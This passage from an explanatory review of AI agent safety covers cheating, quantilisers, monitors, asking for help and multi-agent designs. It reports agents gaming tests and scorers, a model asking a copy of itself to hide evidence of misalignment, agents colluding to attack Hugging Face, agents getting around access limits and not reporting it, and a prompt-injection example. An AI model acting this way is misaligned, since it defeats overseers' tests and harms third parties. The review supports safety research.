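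Training also affects how often models cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without making it cheat more, at least on the tasks in that test.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A capable agent would be less worrying if its failures were random. Hägele and colleagues studied this with their split of error into bias (consistent errors) and variance (inconsistent ones). Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error due to variance:

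$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

This share can rise while both kinds of error fall. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, variance makes up 40% of its error. If a large model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, variance makes up 67% of its error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned or acted for longer, variance made up a larger share of their error. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so the fact that harder questions need more reasoning doesn't fully explain the pattern.

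Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, although this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

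RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that larger models were more coherent in most of the paper's settings, and that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the everyday one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could have produced the paper's results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure groups together failures that have different causes and remedies.

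Even if strong models fail inconsistently, their failures may still cause harm. An agent with a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake on each task will make about ten such mistakes in 1,000 tasks. Hägele and colleagues showed with o4-mini that averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent usually can't do this with irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's files.

An agent can also pursue one harmful aim in different ways. A cart whose aim is to keep its wheels turning might swerve left around a barrier on one trip and break through it on the next. Although the aim is the same on both trips, a measure that compares outcomes could count much of the difference as variance.

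Capability can also outweigh inconsistency. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. On this view, an agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with 100 units that applies 30% coherently has 30. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* says that arguments about AI risk don't require AI systems to be more coherent than people.

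Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws. They warn that if an objective is flawed, bias from that flaw could become the main source of error as more capable agents make fewer errors of other kinds. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who deliberately gave agents flawed objectives.

### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

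Designers can also limit an agent deliberately. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced, starts from a trusted policy, such as the choices a careful person would make, and ranks those choices by the proxy objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would make each choice, rather than looking for the best possible action.

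Suppose a human driver would steer the delivery cart through the kitchen once in 10,000 trips, doing 1,000 points of harm. The proxy objective measures only speed, and the scores for ordinary trips are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. The kitchen trip scores just above 10, so a cart that maximises speed would choose it every time.

| How the cart chooses | Average speed score | Average harm | Total |
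|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the driver | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Top 50% of trips | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Top 10% of trips | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Top 1% of trips | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| Fastest trip | about 10 | 1,000 | about −990 |

The harm rises because the quantiliser discards some choices and makes the remaining ones more likely. With $q=10\%$, each remaining choice becomes ten times as likely. No choice can become more than $1/q$ times as likely, so if harm is never negative,

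$$\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm under the trusted policy}$$

This bound holds even if the designers don't know which choices are harmful, as long as the trusted policy is safe on average. If the driver used the kitchen once in 100 trips, the average harm would already be 10 points, and taking the top 10% could raise it to 100.

A quantiliser's limit can be expressed in bits. Selecting from the top fraction $q$ of actions moves the policy $\log_2(1/q)$ bits from the trusted one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The top 10% corresponds to about 3.3 bits, and each further bit doubles the bound on harm. These bits differ from the rate in earlier sections, which measures how much the action depends on the situation.

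The guarantee weakens if the agent quantilises every small decision separately. Quantilising whole trips with $q=50\%$ at most doubles the expected harm. But if the cart quantilises each of 20 turns with $q=50\%$, a particular sequence of turns can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. The method also can't do much for a task that the trusted policy almost never completes.

Simply using a smaller network offers no such guarantee. A small network may find few actions, but they aren't necessarily ones a careful person would take.

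### When using less information makes an agent robust

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, penalise an agent for the information it takes from its observations. Here, capacity means bits. The agent predicts its next representation $z$ and pays only for what it failed to predict:

$$\text{adjusted reward}=\text{reward}-\lambda\ln\frac{\phi(z\mid s)}{m(z\mid z_{\text{previous}},a)}$$

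In this formula, $\phi$ is the probability of the representation after the agent observes the situation $s$, $m$ is the probability it predicted from its previous representation and action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the cart sees for certain that a corridor is clear. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is about 0.11 if the cart had given this a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it had given it 50%.

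The penalty changes how the agent behaves as well as what it notices. In a driving simulation, agents under a tight limit overtook fewer cars and kept a greater distance from the car in front, because overtaking and tailgating require precise information about other cars. They used more bits when another car was within 15 metres.

Agents that used less information also coped better with disturbances. They kept more of their reward when observations were missing, a simulated robot was made heavier or friction was reduced. In another test, deliberate disturbances turned over four-legged robots that used 3 or more bits per observation, but not those that used fewer.

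Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent with rewards above zero loses at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

when it stops observing and relies on its own predictions. Here $C$ is the number of nats it normally uses per episode and $R_{\max}$ is the most it can earn. An agent that uses 0.02 nats loses at most 10% of the maximum. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds the maximum and says nothing.

These benefits depend on the reward. The driving agents lost reward when they collided, and keeping their distance let them avoid collisions using little information. If the penalty for a collision is too small, an agent does better by ignoring people, which takes even less information, just as the cart ignored a one-in-a-million danger. Eysenbach and colleagues found that agents use more bits on observations that matter more for future reward. An agent trained this way has no incentive to keep information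 about something the reward omits.

A penalty on information can even favour a harmful policy. In the traffic task of Pan and colleagues, the harmful policy of stopping the car on the ramp takes almost no information, while merging requires the agent to watch other cars. Only larger networks found the harmful policy, but a penalty on bits would probably have favoured it, so limiting parameters and limiting bits can have opposite effects on the same failure.

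Eysenbach and colleagues say the method's main limitation is lower reward on the training task, which they think is probably unavoidable. They tested the agent under disturbances to sensors and physics, but did not test whether it would recognise a new kind of danger.

### What strong agents did in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting faults in the test and using forbidden methods as cheating.

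The cheating was common enough to make the results unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when it discarded those attempts. METR considers none of these figures robust, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect cheating.

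Much of this is probably not due to a lack of capacity. METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported that in one incident the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An agent must represent what its overseers want to see in order to hide something from them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The first agents to look for ways to cheat usually had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible, so they could not pass by honest work, as in *ImpossibleBench*.

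Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so they had not forgotten the task's limits. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

The agents did have one important false belief. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Without this mistake, the agents would have had less reason to keep investigating the scorer. More memory or parameters would not have corrected it, because the agents were missing a fact about the scorer.

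The agents also achieved things together that none could have done alone. Limiting each agent's capacity therefore offers less protection when agents can share what they learn. METR's account has gaps, since the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long records and some activity was missing from their data.

Ordinary errors can lead to unsafe behaviour too. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine tasks and simulated seven kinds of problem, such as missing files, web pages that would not load and denied permissions. Nobody was trying to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did something the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as getting around an access restriction or emailing a stranger. Agents failed to report about half of these actions. The same method found only one action of this severity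 in 406 successful runs without errors.

Runs with unsafe actions were longer than other runs with errors, which suggests that the agents acted unsafely while looking for another way to finish. One agent was asked to download a dataset, but the website repeatedly rejected its requests. The agent searched more and more widely, found the owner's email address in a résumé and sent an unsolicited request for the data.

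Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These included searching beyond the task and getting around restrictions, which take skill. The other eight showed no steady rise. Jha and colleagues treat the link with capability as tentative because they ran few tests on most models. Giving GPT-5 more time to think did not reduce unsafe behaviour.

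Lost detail does explain some of these failures. In one run, a website returned an ordinary web page instead of the requested dataset. The agent analysed the page as if it were the data and reported meaningless findings as a success. It had treated two situations that required different actions as the same. But the agent that emailed the dataset's owner knew that the website had refused its requests. Remembering the refusal better would not have stopped it, because these agents needed a reason to stop when a task was blocked.

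### Good or flawed objective, low or high capacity

Capacity has different effects depending on whether the objective is good. The support for each combination also varies.

| Objective | Capacity | Expected failure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | The agent misses a danger, merges situations or loses a rule, and causes an accident. | Strong for specific limits, from proofs and from experiments that removed rules from summaries. |
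| Good | High | The agent makes fewer errors, and those left on hard tasks may be inconsistent. | Moderate. Hägele and colleagues found this mainly in benchmarks, and the trend with size was mixed. |
| Flawed | Low | The agent misses difficult exploits but still uses easy ones, or pursues a crude proxy. | Moderate. The Wordle test supports the first part, but few studies vary size alone. |
| Flawed | High | The agent exploits the flaw skilfully, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. | Good in simulations. In language models, the result depends on training and on whether honest work can succeed. |

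Designers usually don't know whether their objective is flawed. Suppose a larger network would prevent 10 accidents a year if the cart's objective is good, but would cause 100 if the objective is flawed. If $p$ is the probability of a flaw, the larger network is safer only when $10(1-p)>100p$, so $p$ must be below about 9%.

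## How can an agent with tight resources be made safe?

Designers may have to keep an agent small because of its hardware, or choose to because a larger agent might exploit a flawed objective. No agent with tight resources can act perfectly in every situation, so a more useful safety standard is based on what its hardware can do.

### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare an agent with the other programs that could run on the same machine. An agent is bounded-optimal if none of them would do better in its environment:

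$$\text{best program}=\arg\max_{\text{programs the machine can run}}\ \text{performance in the environment}$$

They contrast this with calculative rationality, in which a system eventually finds the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind always finds the right move, but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

Suppose people sometimes step out 1 metre in front of the delivery cart. Ignoring braking distance, its designers can choose among three programs:

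| Program | Speed | Time to check an image | Distance covered meanwhile | People hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough check, fast driving | 2 m/s | 2 s | 4 m | All |
| Quick check, fast driving | 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | The 5% it fails to recognise |
| Thorough check, slow driving | 0.4 m/s | 2 s | 0.8 m | None |

A cart with unlimited computing power would drive fast and stop only for people. The program that checks quickly and drives fast behaves the same way on nearly every trip. The program that checks thoroughly and drives slowly behaves differently on every trip, but it is the only one that hits nobody.

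Bounded optimality does not guarantee safety, because the best program depends on how the designers score performance. If they care mostly about speed, the best program is the one that uses the quick check. They can instead look for the best program whose expected harm stays below a fixed limit. If the only programs below the limit are useless, such as one that never moves, more training will not help. The designers then need a better machine or an easier task.

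Russell and Subramanian show how to build bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. The designers of a large neural network cannot find its best program, so they have to settle for one that meets the limit on harm.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) proposes a similar standard for very capable agents. Their behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily optimal. To be useful, this standard needs to specify a maximum failure rate, since even a tiny rate can cause many failures across a large fleet of agents.

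### Weighting compression by harm

A compressed agent can ignore a rare danger because the danger adds little to its average loss. Designers can change this by measuring distortion differently. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. If a loss of $L$ occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, and nothing else goes wrong, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon L}{\alpha}\quad\text{when }\varepsilon\le\alpha$$

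*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies CVaR at each step of a task, so the agent considers the worst fraction of possible next states.

The earlier cart with one state too few must merge either occupied corridors with empty ones or dry floors with damp ones. As before, merging the floors loses 0.01 points on every trip. Suppose a person is in the corridor once in a million trips, and hitting them loses 1,000 points.

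| Trips included in the average | Loss from merging corridors | Loss from merging floors | Better merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.01 | Corridors |
| Worst 50% | 0.002 | 0.01 | Corridors |
| Worst 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | Floors |
| Worst one in a million | 1,000 | 0.01 | Floors |

If the cart optimizes the ordinary average, it merges the corridors and hits people. If it optimizes CVaR with $\alpha$ below 10%, it merges the floors instead. The cart could also merge the corridors and stop in both, but it would lose a point on almost every trip.

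Some methods of merging states hide the danger by averaging. In the framework of Abel and colleagues, the reward of a merged state is a weighted average of its members' rewards. If each corridor state is weighted by how often it occurs, entering the merged corridor appears to be worth about 0.999 points, so the cart has no reason to stop. Their rule against merging states with very different action values would keep the corridors separate, but it may require more states than the machine has.

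*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) conjectures that a looser way of merging situations, based on their value, fails only in rare situations. The average loss would then be small because the low probability of these failures would offset the large losses they cause, but this would not protect the person in the corridor. Designers also cannot count on clever learning to make up for a bad merger. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent can lose by treating merged states as one, and finds that in the worst case no agent avoids this loss.

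Designers could compare mergers by their worst outcomes alone, which requires no probabilities. But if the roof might collapse whatever the cart does, with a loss of 5,000 points, both mergers have the same worst outcome. To tell them apart, the designers would have to count only losses that a finer representation could prevent.

To use CVaR, designers must have the danger in their data and score it roughly correctly. If they scored a collision at 10 points, averaging over the worst 1% of trips would again favour merging the corridors, while averaging over the worst 0.01% would not. If nobody thought of the danger and it never appeared in the data, no choice of $\alpha$ would give it any weight.

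### Asking for help

An agent may be able to avoid a danger that nobody listed if it asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied what this can guarantee. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Write $\mu_t$ for the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at step $t$ if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding one for the whole task is

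$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\dots\times\mu_T$$

Small risks add up over a long task, so Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk, compared with that of a mentor it can ask for help, to approach zero as the task gets longer. The share of steps on which it asks must also approach zero. They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest perhaps avoiding applications that have no such mentor.

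The agent never observes the probabilities, so it relies on local generalisation, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk from copying that action is at most $L$ times the distance between the situations, where $L$ is a constant.

Even with this assumption, no agent can meet both requirements in every environment. Suppose situations lie along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right. The agent has asked for help in only a few sections and must guess in the rest. With $L=1$, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000. But over a million steps the agent makes about 500,000 wrong guesses, which reduces its chance of avoiding a catastrophe to about four in a million, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid one.

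Plaut and colleagues get a guarantee by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy's actions differ from the mentor's. It then picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor has never taken that policy's proposed action in a similar situation, the agent asks for help. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

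If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the guarantee on extra risk shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on questions grows in proportion to $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, these factors are:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, as a share of steps | Factor for extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
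| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

The figures show how the guarantee weakens, but they don't measure how often a real agent would ask. A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers, so the agent would need a much shorter description of the image for the guarantee to be useful.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in settings where some mistakes are permanent. To show why such an agent needs help, they describe one that faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying them. They acknowledge that the number of questions is still barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce it. Their algorithm also needs exact distances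 between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one is an open problem.

Limited capacity makes detection harder. If the cart represents occupied and empty corridors the same way, the distance between their representations is zero, so the cart never asks about a person. The detector must keep distinctions that the policy discards, which uses some of the capacity the designers wanted to save.

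Designers using this approach have to know which features make two situations similar in risk, though they don't have to name the danger. They also need a mentor who can answer in time. If they leave out an important feature, the agent will treat a dangerous situation as familiar and carry on.

### A simple controller as backup

A human mentor cannot respond within a tenth of a second, so fast machines need an automatic backup. Control engineers use a design called the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the complex one can cause harm. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the simple controller, so it holds however limited the complex one is. Unlike the aircraft safety nets, this design does not need a table of correct advice.

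The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the four-wheeled cart drives at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and start braking, and then slows by 2 metres per second each second. Its stopping distance is

$$2\times0.2+\frac{2^2}{2\times2}=1.4\text{ metres}$$

If someone steps out 1.2 metres ahead, the switch comes too late even if every part works perfectly. The cart would stop in time at 1.8 metres per second, so the monitor also needs to limit the cart's speed near doorways.

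An unstable machine may be beyond recovery while it still looks safe. Take the balancing cart whose lean triples at every step. Suppose its controller can correct at most 10 centimetres of lean per step, and bumps can add up to 1 centimetre. The simple controller can keep a lean of $x$ centimetres from growing only if

$$3x-10+1\le x\quad\text{or}\quad x\le4.5$$

A cart leaning by 5 centimetres is still nearly upright, but if bumps keep pushing it the wrong way, the lean grows to 6, 9 and then 18 centimetres despite the strongest possible correction.

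The monitor must check each correction before the cart carries it out, and allow only those that keep the next lean within 4.5 centimetres after the worst possible bump. Waiting until the lean reaches 4.5 centimetres is not enough, because one wrong push of 10 centimetres would take even an upright cart past the limit. The monitor needs an accurate sensor, because an error of 1 centimetre in the measured lean becomes 3 centimetres by the next step, which uses up most of the margin. The simple controller must also receive enough bits about the lean to satisfy the data-rate theorem.

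For many agents, nobody can calculate the set of recoverable states. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm while the agent runs. Keeping several interpretations of the safety rule, each with its own probability, would stop the system from committing to a wrong one. The paper leaves open how to represent harm and how to handle errors in the estimated probabilities.

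Engineers who build a simplex system must know what counts as harm, how the machine moves and which action makes it safe. If they lack any of this knowledge, the proof may not hold. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, its stopping distance rises to 2.4 metres, and a monitor that switches at 1.4 metres will act too late.

### Restricting tasks and surroundings

Designers can also keep an agent away from situations it can't handle. Russell and Subramanian describe an early dispute over this idea. In 1987 Levesque and Brachman suggested limiting the complexity of the environment so that an agent could reason correctly and still be fast enough. Doyle and Patil argued strongly against this in 1991. A restriction that is too limiting for a general-purpose agent may still suit a machine with one job.

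Suppose the building runs the delivery cart only at night, behind locked doors. People are then in the corridor on 1 trip in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. A sensor stops the cart when someone opens a door, but misses 1 entry in 100. If the lock and the sensor fail independently, an undetected person is in the corridor on 1 trip in 100,000. The risk may be much higher if a power cut both unlocks the doors and turns off the sensor.

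The agent also needs a safe action to take when it reaches the boundary. A balancing cart has none until someone supports it. A monitor that can't detect water can't keep the cart off wet floors.

Software agents have similar boundaries. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that current products restrict six kinds of access: tools and commands, files and directories, networks, execution environments, code repositories or cloud resources, and interfaces and credentials. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has no network access by default. Other software enforces these limits, so they still apply if compaction removes a rule from the agent's context.

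*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) tested a system in which an agent could act only through predefined types of action. Software checked the agent's permissions and validated each request before anything happened. The system completed 23 of 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions. It got stuck on an ambiguous request in one failed task and left a multi-step task unfinished in the other, but neither failure changed any company data. The paper reports that the restrictions made the system more useful as well as safer. With only 25 trials, the true rate of unsafe actions could be as high as about 11%.

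Restrictions require designers to know what the agent can handle and what harm each permitted action can do. An email tool allowed for sending reports can also send confidential files. If designers can't list the harmful actions but trust some existing policy, a quantiliser can still limit the expected harm.

### Dividing a task among limited agents

Some tasks require more abilities than designers want any one agent to have. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), proposes dividing such tasks among several deliberately limited agents. It argues that AI researchers should design limits on information, computation, authority and available actions into agents, whereas the field has mostly treated these limits as obstacles.

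The main example is an assistant that reads private email, browses the web and sends messages. A malicious web page could contain instructions that trick it into sending private email to an attacker. In the proposed design, one agent summarises the email, another browses in an isolated environment, and a third sends only approved messages. Private information must then cross an interface between agents before it can leak, and software can log, filter or block it there.

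Hyland and colleagues want designers to remove particular abilities on purpose, whereas pruning, quantisation and distillation usually aim to preserve a model's abilities while using fewer resources. They acknowledge open problems with this approach. An agent whose planning is limited might compensate with other resources, and some useful abilities may be inseparable from dangerous ones. An agent with too little foresight may also follow disastrous short-sighted policies on long tasks.

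They don't claim this design suits every task. Some tasks need one agent that can consider everything together, and communication between agents takes time and computation. The coordinating agent could also gain the broad powers the design is supposed to prevent. They suggest giving it a narrow role and having other agents check its decisions.

### How limited agents fail together

Limited agents that are safe on their own can become unsafe when they interact. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example with two agents. One never asks to run any program, and the other halts when it is alone. When they can exchange messages, the second agent asks to run a forbidden program, a problem that testing each agent alone would miss.

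Hyland and colleagues accept this objection. If each component $i$ satisfies its own safety condition $P_i$, the whole system may still fail to satisfy the overall condition $G$:

$$P_1\wedge P_2\wedge\dots\wedge P_n\;\nRightarrow\;G$$

They call for theorems that establish when safety carries over from the parts to the whole. They consider modular design an engineering heuristic rather than a guarantee until such theorems exist.

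Adding more checkers may help less than expected if they share blind spots. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss only one dangerous action in a million. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about 0.5% of dangerous actions, which is 5,000 times as many. Copies of the same compressed model are especially likely to share blind spots. Hyland and colleagues recommend that checkers use different models, data, tools or sources of evidence.

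Limited agents may also cooperate where unlimited ones would not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem by Neyman about players who repeat this game a fixed number of times. Unlimited players always betray each other in equilibrium. If each player's number of internal states is below a limit that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, mostly cooperative play is also an equilibrium. Such cooperation is welcome between two delivery carts, but it could defeat a safety check if it arises between an agent and its checker.

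To divide a task safely, designers must know which combinations of abilities are dangerous and every channel through which agents can combine them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, used a channel that OpenAI had not intended. When agents belong to different organisations, no single designer may know all the channels. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, sets out a framework for such cases.
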